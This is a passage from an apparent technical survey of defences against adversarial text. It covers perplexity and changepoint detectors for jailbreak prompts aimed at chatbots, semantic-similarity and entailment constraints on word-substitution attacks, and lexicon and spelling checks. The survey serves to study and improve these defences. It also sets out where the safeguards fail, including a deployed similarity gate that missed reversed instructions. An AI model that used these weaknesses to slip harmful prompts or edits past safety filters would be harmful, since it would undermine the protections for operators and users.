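1. It computes the entropies for the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message. Their median μ is the baseline. The spread σ is 1.4826 times the median distance from μ, a constant that makes σ match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.
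2. It converts the entropy of each token in the user's message into a standard score, Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ.
3. It keeps a running total, Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k), which starts at zero and can never fall below it. The constant k, which is zero in the main experiments, can be set higher to make the detector ignore small rises.
4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The estimated start of the strange passage is the token after the total was last zero.

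This type of running total is called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the following invented example μ is 2, σ is 1, k is 0 and h is 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Standard score | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

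Over the first four tokens, the rises and falls in entropy cancel out and the total keeps returning to zero. From the fifth token onwards, the entropy stays about one spread above the baseline. No single value stands out, but the total passes 4 at the eighth token, and the detector correctly places the start of the change at the fifth.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attacks from five methods, several of which aim for fluent text, and on 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to have the same range of perplexities as the fluent attacks. They report AUROC and F1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of attacks that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Blocking every prompt in this test would give an F1 of 0.67.

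| Chatbot | Best windowed filter, F1 | Changepoint detector, F1 | Best windowed filter, AUROC | Changepoint detector, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

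The prompts were matched so that whole-input perplexity would do no better than guessing, and its AUROCs were between 0.46 and 0.51. The changepoint detector was clearly better than windowed perplexity on three of the six chatbots and about level or slightly better on the rest, apart from a lower AUROC on Vicuna-7B.

The improvement comes from adding up evidence across tokens, not from using entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues added up each token's negative log-probability instead of entropy, F1 on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. They kept entropy because the system prompt gives a natural baseline for it.

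The changepoint detector's advantage also disappeared when they set the threshold without any examples of the attack method under test, as an operator must whenever a new attack appears. Its average F1 was then between 0.45 and 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windows. These scores are low partly because each test contained many more ordinary prompts than attacks, but the comparison between the two detectors is fair.

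The detector is too error-prone to block messages by itself. In a separate test on LLaMA-2-7B, it caught 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary prompts. With a more unusual set of ordinary prompts and a newly tuned threshold, it wrongly flagged 18%. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also imitated real traffic with a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. If the detector caught 84% of attacks and wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary prompts in that stream, it would flag about 610 attacks and 2,980 ordinary prompts, so five out of six alarms would be false.

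They propose using it to decide which prompts need a further check by Llama Guard, a slower safety classifier from Meta that takes meaning into account. In the stream, this cut Llama Guard's workload by 42% with no loss of accuracy. They picked the setting that gave this reduction after seeing the results on the same stream, so the reduction in practice may be smaller.

### Code, mathematics and specialist text

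Program code, web addresses and formulas can trigger a perplexity filter because they contain names and numbers that are hard to predict. Such a filter will block messages from programmers and scientists more often than casual conversation.

Specialist prose can also mislead a perplexity filter. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tests such a filter on documents that a chatbot retrieves to answer questions. The ordinary financial passages averaged a perplexity of 20.1, while the adversarial ones averaged 11.4. The AUROC was 0.197, which means that if one passage is drawn from each group, the ordinary one has the higher perplexity about four times out of five. Blocking low-perplexity passages instead would remove many of the most reliable ones. On general-knowledge questions, the two groups overlapped almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.548.

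Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately raised the perplexity of their ordinary prompts to about three times that of the fluent attacks. At its best F1, a fifteen-token windowed filter then blocked 99% of the ordinary prompts. The changepoint detector's false-positive rate was much lower, at the 18% mentioned above. One likely reason is that text can have high perplexity without high entropy. For example, a model may assign high probability to a common word where the text has a part number. But the detector takes its baseline from the system prompt, so it could still flag a legitimate message that has high entropy throughout.

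Perplexity filters work better when the scoring model suits the text. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) applies ONION to program code and replaces GPT-2 with CodeGPT, a model of the same design trained on code. For languages other than English, GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probabilities than a model with more varied training data, according to *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text. However, each change of model requires a new threshold. Boreiko and colleagues avoid this by using bigram counts.

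### The six test sentences

These verdicts are again based on reasoning, and they assume that each text arrives inside an ordinary message of about 200 words and that the windowed filter's threshold is about 1,000. A whole-input filter would probably pass all six, because the rest of the message would dominate the average.

| Text | Ten-token window | ONION | Changepoint detector |
|---|---|---|---|
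| "A grates, lanky flick" | Uncertain | May remove "grates" | Passes |
| "among those peopleg" | Uncertain | Probably removes "peopleg" | Passes |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Blocks | Removes some words at most | May raise an alarm |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Passes | May remove "motorbike" | Passes |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Passes | May remove "Gargantuan" | Passes |
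| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | Passes | Removes nothing | Passes |

The string of office words is the only text that a windowed filter should reliably catch, since nearly every token in it is improbable. ONION is poorly suited to this string because when it deletes one word, the others keep the perplexity high, so no single word stands out as much as "cf" does in a normal sentence.

ONION is better at finding isolated faults, but it was designed for inserted words, and most of these faults are substitutions. Removing "grates" happens to leave a readable phrase about a lanky flick. Removing "peopleg" leaves "among those", whereas correcting the spelling would have restored the original. Removing "Gargantuan" also removes the reviewer's opinion of the character interaction.

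Chomsky's sentence probably passes because it is so famous that a model assigns fairly high probability to "ideas sleep furiously" after "Colorless green". A windowed filter might well block a new sentence that is equally grammatical and absurd.

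## Semantic similarity constraints

An edited text can be fluent and still mean something else, so most word-substitution generators also require semantic similarity, which is closeness in meaning between the edited text and the original. (A trained generator can receive the same score as part of its reward.)

### Cosine similarity in two dimensions

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each vector has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Doubling v to (8, 6) doubles both its length and the dot product, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The dot product of u and (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0.

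Some programs convert the cosine into another score. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) divides the angle between the embeddings by 180 degrees and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.91 for u and v. A threshold therefore means little unless the reader knows the formula and the embedding model.

### Comparing the swapped words

Word embeddings, like masked language models, tend to confuse opposites, which occur in similar contexts. In GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, corrected this by moving the vectors, and TextFooler takes its synonyms from their embeddings. With the distance d between two words defined as 1 minus their cosine, their program minimises the sum of three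 penalties:

- max(0, 1 − d) for each pair of antonyms, which disappears once the two vectors are at least at right angles
- d for each pair of synonyms, which disappears only when the vectors point the same way
- the increase in d for each pair of words that were close neighbours before, which keeps the rest of the space roughly as it was

Two existing databases supplied the 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs. The adjustment raised the correlation between GloVe's similarity scores and human ratings of word pairs from 0.41 to 0.58. An average human rater reaches 0.78.

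The nearest neighbours of "expensive" no longer include "cheaper" or "inexpensive", but they now include "afford". The neighbours of "east" changed from "west" and "north" to "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", which are close in meaning but can seldom replace "east" in a sentence.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured this weakness on news items that TextFooler had attacked. They tested how well a cosine threshold separates true synonyms from five kinds of bad replacement. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing:

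| Bad replacement | Separation from true synonyms |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.980 |
| Random rare word | 0.919 |
| Random common word | 0.900 |
| Synonym of the word in another sense | 0.627 |
| Another form of the same word | 0.433 |

The word constraint is excellent at removing antonyms but poor at removing substitutions such as "urge" for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Its score for wrong inflections is below 0.5 because other forms of a word tend to be closer to it than its synonyms are. Raising the threshold therefore discards real synonyms before wrong inflections.

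Chiang and Lee also found that a word's 30 nearest neighbours contain, on average, only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. That figure is probably too low, because they counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, a lexical database. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* that WordNet does not list "great" as a synonym of "good".

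### Comparing whole sentences

Word constraints don't account for the surrounding sentence, so many generators also compare sentence embeddings. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which comes in two versions. The faster one averages the embeddings of the words and of adjacent word pairs, then passes the average through a small neural network. The more accurate one first adjusts each word's representation to its context. On a standard benchmark, their similarity scores had correlations of 0.72 and 0.78, respectively, with human ratings.

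*Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) trained BERT to produce better sentence embeddings. The training data was about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. During training, a classifier predicted the label from the two embeddings and their difference. Cosine similarities between the resulting embeddings had an average correlation of 0.75 with human ratings across seven datasets, compared with 0.71 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. Averaging BERT's outputs without this training gave 0.55, worse than averaging GloVe's word embeddings.

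Sentence similarity is a weak check on single-word swaps because the unchanged words dominate the score. Suppose an encoder averages n word embeddings that are equally long and at right angles to one another. If an unrelated word replaces one of the words, the cosine is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.90 for ten words and 0.98 for fifty. TextFooler reduces the problem by comparing only the swapped word and the seven words on either side. For those 15 words, the formula gives 0.93.

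When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item with random common words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's average similarity score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Generators often set their minimum score at 0.85 or lower. Antonym replacements scored about as high as synonym replacements, and wrong inflections scored highest.

Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler's similarity scores fell almost linearly as the share of changed words rose, with an R² of 0.94 for text classification. They took this as a sign that both measures are useful. It also suggests that the similarity score added little information beyond the share of words changed, although the regression rests on only 15 combinations of dataset and victim model. The similarity check still removed some bad candidates. In a remark about animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was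 used and with "diction" when it was not.

### Negation and antonyms in newer embedding models

Newer encoders still have trouble with negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine recent models scored the negation as more similar, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96. The models did better on average. Among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, they scored the paraphrase as more similar than the negation 77% of the time.

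Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 models on several kinds of altered sentence. A model failed if it scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as a real paraphrase:

| Change to the original | Failures |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles ("the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger") | 21% |
| Deleted detail | 10% |
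| More general word ("animal" for "snake") | 9% |

The choice of training data explains much of the difference between models. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues tested 60 encoders and found that those trained only to match questions with answers are barely sensitive to negation, probably because a negated answer still answers the question. Most encoders trained on paraphrase collections that included entailment data were highly sensitive to it. When entailment data made up only 0.24% of a much larger training mix, the sensitivity disappeared. The best model in *Sentence Smith*, sentence-t5-large, belongs to a family trained mainly on entailment data, which fits this explanation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) proposes further training on contrasting examples written by a large language model.

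In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed program that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. The program caught none of 56 edits that changed the meaning. Replacing "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A higher threshold would have caught that edit, but no threshold could have separated the harmful edits, which scored between 0.83 and 0.9997, from the faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

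Part of the difficulty is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but rephrase it by changing nearly every word. Frias therefore also compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original. The two best encoders separated these fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, while the deployed encoder was close to chance. This comparison is more relevant to a word-substitution generator, whose candidates all share most of their words with the original. A well-chosen encoder may therefore work better with such a generator than the audit's main result suggests, but the test used only ten pairs of each kind.

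Long sentences remain difficult for similarity constraints. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about a university grant programme. Adding "very well" to "may be available" lowered the cosine similarity between the two versions to 0.96, but also negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

### Testing for contradiction

An entailment model takes two sentences as input and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To test for equal meaning, a generator can require entailment in both directions. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a substitution changes "a kid is running" to "a girl is running". The new sentence entails the original, but not the reverse, so the two-way test rejects the edit. A looser test that rejects only contradictions would accept it.

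Processing sentences in pairs is slow when searching a large collection. Reimers and Gurevych estimate that BERT would need 65 hours to find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, compared with about five seconds for Sentence-BERT. The difference matters much less when generating adversarial text, because the generator compares every candidate with the same original, so both methods need about one model run per candidate.

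*Sentence Smith* keeps an altered sentence only if an entailment model labels it a contradiction of the original with more than 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 of the remaining pairs and found a change of meaning in 98 to 100% of them. But every edit was designed to change the meaning, so this result doesn't measure how often the model would miss a change of meaning.

Frias tried an entailment model instead of cosine similarity. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of instructions and 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the confidence interval for its AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been useless or moderately useful on that set.

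Entailment models are also vulnerable to the attacks they would have to check. TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT entailment model from 89.4% to 4.0%. A generator that tries enough candidates is likely to find some that an entailment check wrongly accepts, even if the generator isn't designed to fool the check.

### Tightening TextFooler's constraints

Morris and colleagues tested how much of TextFooler's success would survive if its constraints matched human judgement. They called the stricter version TFAdjusted and built it in three steps:

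1. They showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing the first with the second generally preserves a sentence's meaning. From the answers they set the minimum cosine between swapped words at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in the released TextFooler program.
2. With that limit in place, they generated texts at sentence thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. Ten people rated each of 100 texts per threshold from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the meaning. At 0.98 the average answer was "agree", which counts as 4, so they chose that value.
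3. They added LanguageTool, the grammar checker, to reject edits that introduce errors.

They also replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with a version of Sentence-BERT, so the old and new sentence thresholds are not on the same scale.

People's ratings of adversarial text depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Jin and colleagues asked about similarity, and film reviews altered by TextFooler scored 0.91 out of 1. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, TextFooler's film reviews averaged only 3.37 out of 5, closest to "not sure".

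TFAdjusted preserved meaning better but rarely fooled the BERT classifiers. The last two rows are collections of entailment problems, for which there were no human ratings:

| Texts | Meaning preserved, before | After | Attack success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
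| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The change also made the altered texts harder to detect. Judges asked whether a one-sentence review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it, where guessing would give 50%. However, the ratings are averages, and the judges often disagreed. At the chosen threshold, an average of only 5.6 of the ten judges picked the most common rating, so some texts that passed may still have changed the meaning.

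Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time to see which of them had stopped the attacks:

| Attack success | Yelp | IMDb | One-sentence reviews | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three constraints | 5.3% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Without the grammar check | 5.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Without the sentence constraint | 22.9% | 45.0% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
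| Without the word constraint | 74.6% | 87.1% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

(The paper gives both 14.8% and 14.3% for the full set of constraints on MNLI.)

Removing the word constraint restored most of the lost success. On IMDb the generator did slightly better than the original TextFooler, although the strict sentence threshold and the grammar check were still in place. A sentence constraint alone therefore offers little protection on long reviews, which give the generator more words to try. The grammar check made almost no difference, but LanguageTool may have missed grammatical errors in the remaining swaps.

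### How much success depended on loose constraints

TextFooler's high success rates depended largely on swaps that people don't accept as synonyms. The search method mattered less. When Morris and colleagues kept their strict constraints but replaced TextFooler's search with GeneticAttack's, success on one-sentence reviews rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, and the attack used about 160 times as many queries.

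The 5 to 15% success rates are best read as results for one kind of edit under one strict definition of meaning, so they don't prove that the classifiers are robust. TFAdjusted can only replace single words, and a word threshold of 0.9 also discards valid synonyms, since many of them are further from the original word than its inflections are. R&R, which rewrites three words at a time, succeeded about three times as often as TextFooler at a sentence threshold of 0.95. However, R&R had no limit on the similarity of individual words, so some of its advantage may again come from a looser rule.

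TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends deriving similarity thresholds from human ratings. Frias's results suggest doing this again for each new kind of text. A rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 on the texts used to fit it, but 0.53, close to guessing, on texts written separately.

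### Whether similar meaning makes text readable

Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning, not how well either is written. An edit can therefore break the grammar of a well-written original without losing its meaning, and a faithful edit of a garbled original will be garbled too.

*Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes that an encoder that averages word vectors gives every ordering of the same words an identical embedding. With such an encoder, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The faster version of the Universal Sentence Encoder gives them different embeddings only because it also includes pairs of adjacent words.

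Large language models are much more sensitive to order. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compares sets of embeddings from one such model using CKA, a measure that equals 1 when two sets have the same structure. Embeddings of shuffled or reversed texts scored 0.67 to 0.71 against those of the texts in normal order, while changing only the prompt that requests the embedding gave scores above 0.90. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models' representations of the same sentences. Agreement was 0.47 on intact sentences, 0.44 when one model received paraphrases and 0.22 when it received scrambled versions. In the models' first layer, however, agreement was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones.

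These experiments suggest that a modern encoder would detect thorough scrambling. Neither experiment measured the cosine between a sentence and its own scrambled version, so they don't establish which threshold would reject the scrambled version. The 21% failure rate for swapped roles suggests that encoders often fail to detect an exchange of just two words.

Inflection is a bigger problem in practice, because both the word and sentence constraints favour wrong forms of the original word. Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often makes such swaps. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, it turned "Skip the film" into "Skip the films", which changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. That edit is harmless, but many others are ungrammatical.

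LanguageTool was supposed to catch these errors. Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's texts contained new grammatical errors, but they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors. Chiang and Lee tested LanguageTool by putting verbs into the wrong form in 1,039 correct sentences. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. TFAdjusted may therefore have exploited a weakness in the grammar checker as well as in the classifier.

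A constraint can also err the other way, by penalising text that people can easily read. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues found that encoders trained on questions and answers score a sentence as less similar to the original after a typo than after a synonym swap. Among encoders built on T5, another Google language model, the larger ones were more tolerant of typos and in some cases scored them as high as synonyms.

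### The six test sentences

These verdicts are again reasoned, not measured. They assume TFAdjusted's two thresholds and an entailment check that works in both directions.

| Text | Word constraint (0.9) | Sentence constraint (0.98) | Two-way entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | Probably rejects "lanky" | Probably rejects | Uncertain |
| "among those peopleg" | No embedding for "peopleg" | Uncertain | Uncertain |
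| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Not a word-for-word edit | Rejects | Rejects |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Probably rejects | Probably rejects | Rejects |
| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Probably rejects | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | No original | No original | No original |

The strict constraints work best on the motorbike sentence, which most perplexity filters would pass. They would probably also reject "Gargantuan", a typical wrong-sense swap for "great", which can mean "large" but doesn't in this review.

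The similarity constraint probably rejects "a grates, lanky flick" because "lanky" is a loose match for "emaciated", not because "grates" is ungrammatical. "Grates" and "grating" are forms of the same verb, so that substitution may well pass. If the generator had made only that change, the phrase would have been just as ungrammatical, and the grammar checker, which flags "a" before a plural, might have had to catch it.

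The word constraint can't score "peopleg" because the word has no entry in the table of word embeddings. Mrkšić and colleagues' version of the table has 76,427 entries. A program could reject every word missing from the table, but it would then also reject names and new words that aren't in it.

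## Checking words against a lexicon

The simplest readability check rejects every word that is not in a lexicon, a list of accepted word forms. The program splits the text at spaces, strips the punctuation, converts capitals to lower case and looks up each word. Any word it can't find is out-of-lexicon, whether it is a misspelling, a surname or new slang. The check needs neither a language model nor an original text for comparison.

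### Why a token vocabulary is not a lexicon

A language model's token vocabulary is also a fixed list, but it includes word fragments as well as whole words, so a generator that uses only valid tokens can still produce invalid words.

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took every replacement from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Their generator produced the test sentence "among those peopleg" by replacing the full stop after "people" with "g". Both tokens are in the vocabulary, but "peopleg" is not in any dictionary. Removing unusual tokens from the vocabulary doesn't solve the problem, since Melamed and colleagues still got garbled prompts from a restricted vocabulary. A lexicon check therefore has to look up whole words after the program has joined the tokens into text.

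### Hard and soft versions

Suppose a text has n words and u of them are missing from the lexicon. A hard lexicon check rejects the text if u is greater than zero. A soft check subtracts a penalty of λ · u/n from the text's score.

If the lexicon contains no surnames, the hard check rejects the ten-word sentence "The film lets Kowalczyk play a freindly teacher with warmth". Correcting "freindly" would not change this, because "Kowalczyk" would still be missing from the lexicon. With λ = 2, the soft penalty is 2 × 2/10 = 0.4, half for the misspelling and half for the surname.

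A generator can avoid penalising the surname by comparing the text with the original. If the original contained "friendly" in place of "freindly", its penalty was 0.2, so the edit added only 0.2. Similarly, the hard version can reject only unknown forms that the original didn't contain. A receiver can't make this comparison, so its check treats "Kowalczyk" and "freindly" alike.

The soft penalty also weakens as the text gets longer. In a 200-word review, the same misspelling adds a penalty of only 2 × 1/200 = 0.01. A generator can fix this by penalising the number of new unknown words instead of their share, but a receiver that used a count would penalise messages for being long.

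### Restricting the candidates in advance

A generator can also offer its search fewer tokens to choose from. Wang and Yu (2025), in *DeRAG*, measured how this affects readability. They scored generated text by its average negative log-likelihood under a masked language model, where a lower score means more expected text:

| Candidate tokens | FEVER (factual claims) | FiQA (financial questions) | SciFact (scientific claims) |
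|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.13 | 6.65 | 7.19 |
| 5,000 | 7.78 | 7.90 | 7.78 |
| 30,522 (all) | 8.78 | 8.77 | 8.84 |

The fall from 8.78 to 7.13 means the masked model assigns each token about five times as much probability on average. But a score of 7.13 is still equivalent to choosing among about 1,250 equally likely tokens, far more than for normal prose.

Part of the improvement also follows from the method itself, because a masked language model filled the smaller pools with tokens it assigned high probability. Some of those tokens were word fragments, so the result supports preselecting probable tokens more than it supports using a lexicon.

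### What belongs in the list

A check against a small lexicon rejects much ordinary text. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used short film reviews in which 5.25% of the words in the test set never occurred in the training set. If unknown words occur independently, rejecting every review that contains a word outside the training vocabulary would eliminate about two thirds of 20-word reviews. With a lexicon that missed one word in 200, the same rule would still reject about 10% of 20-word reviews and 63% of 200-word ones.

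A very large lexicon has the opposite fault, because more misspellings happen to match a listed word. Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, used an English list of 466,551 words and found 26 that differ from "like" by a single character, among them "lime", "Mike" and "glike". Adding or replacing one letter in "like" can produce 226 different strings, so about one in nine of them would pass the check. (Their 26 words don't include any made by deleting a letter, such as "lie".)

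Several kinds of word need a decision of their own:

- Inflected forms: a list of base forms would reject "films" and "grating". Listing every form solves this, but "grates" then passes wherever it appears.
- Names: the check can accept any capitalised word, but then it also accepts capitalised misspellings. In text that is all in lower case, like the one-sentence film reviews, the rule is useless.
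- Compounds: German writes compounds as single words and forms new ones freely, so no finite list can cover them. The check could accept any string that splits into listed words, but in English that rule would let "hourahead" through.
- Slang and dialect: words such as "finna" may be common in speech and on social media long before a dictionary includes them.
- Code and web addresses: these consist largely of invented names, so the program has to recognise and skip them.
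- Several languages: "und" is a misspelling of "and" in English and the correct word in German. Combining the two lexicons makes the check more lenient in both languages. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program first has to decide where each word ends.

The program also has to clean up the text before looking up words. Bhalerao and colleagues describe ten ways in which people or programs disguise words, including putting spaces or punctuation inside a word, using accented look-alike letters and repeating vowels. They found some of these disguises in public Facebook posts. A word split by a space may pass as two shorter words.

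A frequency threshold can replace the yes-or-no list, so that the check accepts any word that occurs at least k times in a reference collection. This admits new slang and well-known names automatically, but a common misspelling such as "recieve" may occur more often on the web than a rare surname or the name of a new medicine. No value of k would then accept the rarer word and reject the misspelling.

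### Correcting misspellings at the receiver

Early defences mostly used word lists to correct text instead of blocking it. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested a generator that mixes misspellings with word substitutions against commercial sentiment classifiers. They then ran its output through a spelling checker from Microsoft that takes context into account. The attack success rates fell sharply:

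| Classifier | IMDb reviews, before | After | Short reviews, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1% | 22.2% | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| IBM | 97.1% | 27.1% | 98.8% | 36.3% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 30.8% |
| Amazon | 100% | 20.8% | 95.7% | 31.1% |
| Facebook's fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% | 65.5% | 28.6% |

The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substitutions that used another real word. The generator doesn't seem to have been designed to account for the checker, and one that was would probably have remained more successful.

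Pruthi and colleagues ran a harder test by attacking the classifier and its defence together. Their defence is a word recogniser, a small neural network that reads a sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and the letters in between, ignoring their order. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" therefore have the same representation, and swapping letters inside words didn't reduce accuracy in the best version of the defence.

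The recogniser can output only 10,000 different words, so it needs a rule for everything else. The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews with three such rules. The attack could insert, delete, swap or replace letters:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Open-source spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, leaving unknown words unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
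| Recogniser, passing unknown words to a second one with 78,000 words | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, replacing unknown words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The version with two recognisers was the most accurate, misidentifying 6.9% of words, compared with 10.6% for the version that substitutes "a" for words it can't identify. But substituting "a" protected the classifier better. The classifier receives the same "a" for every altered word the recogniser can't identify, so the attacker has fewer distinct inputs to try.

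The accuracy of an older classifier that reads only whole words fell from 79.2% to 58.6% after one edit. BERT lost more accuracy because it splits each misspelling into a different set of fragments, while the older classifier treats every unknown word as the same symbol.

Replacing unknown words with "a" reduced accuracy on unaltered sentence pairs from 89% to 84% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because it removed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not cause this drop and protected slightly better against a single edit.

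Pruthi and colleagues found that people could still recognize the original sentiment in 48 of 50 misspelled reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. A filter that blocked the misspelled reviews as unreadable would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

### Spelling repair with current language models

Newer models still lose accuracy on misspelled text, and spelling repair helps them less. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random typing errors to one word in ten. Replacing letters with their keyboard neighbours lowered the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four reasoning tests from 91% to 82%, and from 91% to 76% when its extended reasoning was switched on.

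They built a detector for four smaller open models that combines three signs of a misspelling:

- The word is rare or missing from the lexicon.
- A small language model gives it a low probability.
- The tokenizer splits it into unusually many pieces for its length.

The detector flags a word if most of these signs are present, and its F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81. A repair program then replaced each flagged word with the most frequent listed word within two single-character edits. It restored the right word in 67% of the misspelled cases, or 70% when it considered only words one edit away. The repairs did not significantly improve accuracy in any of eight combinations of model and test, and significantly reduced it in one. Each combination had only 100 questions, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

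An ordinary spelling checker did no better. Zhu and colleagues report that it recovered 30% of the lost accuracy in one setting and lowered accuracy further in two others. But the original losses were small. Across the four settings, the checker's effect ranged from about three more correct answers per 100 questions to four fewer, which could easily be chance.

A wrong correction can do more harm than the misspelling it replaces, because the misspelling still carries information about the intended word, while a wrong dictionary word looks normal and changes the question. When Zhu and colleagues reduced the weight a model gives to unusual tokens, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by up to 31 percentage points. This suggests that deleting unknown words would also do harm.

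The type of task probably explains much of the difference from the earlier results. A film review usually contains several clues to its sentiment, so a classifier can do without one of them, but a mathematics problem may state each quantity only once. If a typing error turns 12 into 21, no lexicon can flag it, because both are valid numbers. Among problems that the models had answered correctly, swapping letters or digits led to a wrong answer in 77% of cases when the swap altered a number and 33% when it didn't.

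### Replacing rare words

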